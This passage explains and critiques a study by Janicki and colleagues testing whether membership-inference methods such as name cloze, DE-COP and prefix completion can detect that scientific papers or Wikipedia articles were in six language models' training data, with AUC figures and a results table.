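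They measured each test by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of members that a test flags against its false-positive rate as the threshold changes. For a random member and a random non-member, the area under it is

AUC = P(member scores higher) + ½ × P(tie).

A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and a useless one has 0.5. If a test only gives a yes-or-no result, the formula becomes

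AUC = ½ × (1 + share of members flagged − false-positive rate).

For example, GPT-4o's name cloze score was 61.2% on scientific papers from 2020 and 50.0% on papers published after its training data ended, which gives an AUC of ½ × (1 + 0.612 − 0.500) = 0.556.

No test did much better than chance on any model, with AUCs ranging from 0.42 to 0.57. Janicki and colleagues conclude that such tests may not be a viable way to detect membership. Stronger models can make the problem worse. In the DE-COP test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original passage 92% of the time for older papers but also 82% of the time for new ones, so it could usually recognise the original without having seen it.

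When every name in a passage was hidden, all six models restored a higher percentage of the names in the older papers. The table compares these percentages with the AUCs for a single hidden name.

| Model | One name, papers (AUC) | One name, Wikipedia (AUC) | All names, older papers | All names, newer papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.556 | 0.500 | 39.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.496 | 0.519 | 19.4% | 15.6% |
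| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.548 | 0.500 | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.519 | 0.538 | 45.8% | 36.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.512 | 0.481 | 29.4% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.547 | 0.521 | 31.0% | 23.8% |

Janicki and colleagues call this their most substantial evidence of memorisation. But hiding all the names hardly widened the average gap between older and newer papers, which was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when only one name was hidden. The gap did become more consistent across models, probably because more blanks per passage make each model's result less noisy.

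A small but steady gap can exist even when the AUC is near 0.5, because the AUC measures how well a single blank classifies a paper. Suppose a tester hid one name in each of 100 passages per work, and GPT-4o had a 61.2% chance of restoring each name in a member and a 50.0% chance in a non-member. If the blanks were independent, GPT-4o would restore more names in the member than in the non-member about 95% of the time. Real works differ in how easy their names are to guess, so the true figure would be lower.

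The samples are too small to show how well the single-name test works. With about 100 papers in each group, GPT-4o's AUC of 0.556 has a margin of error of about ±0.07, so the test could be useless or slightly useful. The agreement between six models is also weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be, because all six were tested on the same papers. If the names in the older papers were easier to guess, every model would do better on them. This is quite likely, since a paper from 2025 may name a method or dataset that did not exist when the models were trained.

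Janicki and colleagues assume that the older papers were in the training data, but acknowledge that this assumption is loose. Any older papers that were not in the data would pull the AUC towards 0.5. If only half of them were in it, an AUC of 0.556 for the whole group would correspond to about 0.61 for that half.

Some of the results near 0.5 come from the scoring. In prefix completion, the researchers flagged a passage only if the answer shared at least 20 tokens in order with the original ending, which was about 37 tokens long. Five of the six models never reached this threshold on any paper, old or new, so their AUC was exactly 0.5. Yet for all six models, the average match was one or two tokens longer on the older papers. Calculating the AUC from match length would have kept this difference, although it could again come from easier text.

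The Wikipedia comparison is harder to interpret. Its members are the December 2020 versions of about 200 articles, and its non-members are the April 2025 versions. Many Wikipedia paragraphs stay the same for years, so some of the "new" passages may have been in the training data in almost the same form. GPT-4o restored 80.3% of the names in both groups. It may have guessed equally well in both or remembered the same sentences in both, and these results cannot show which.
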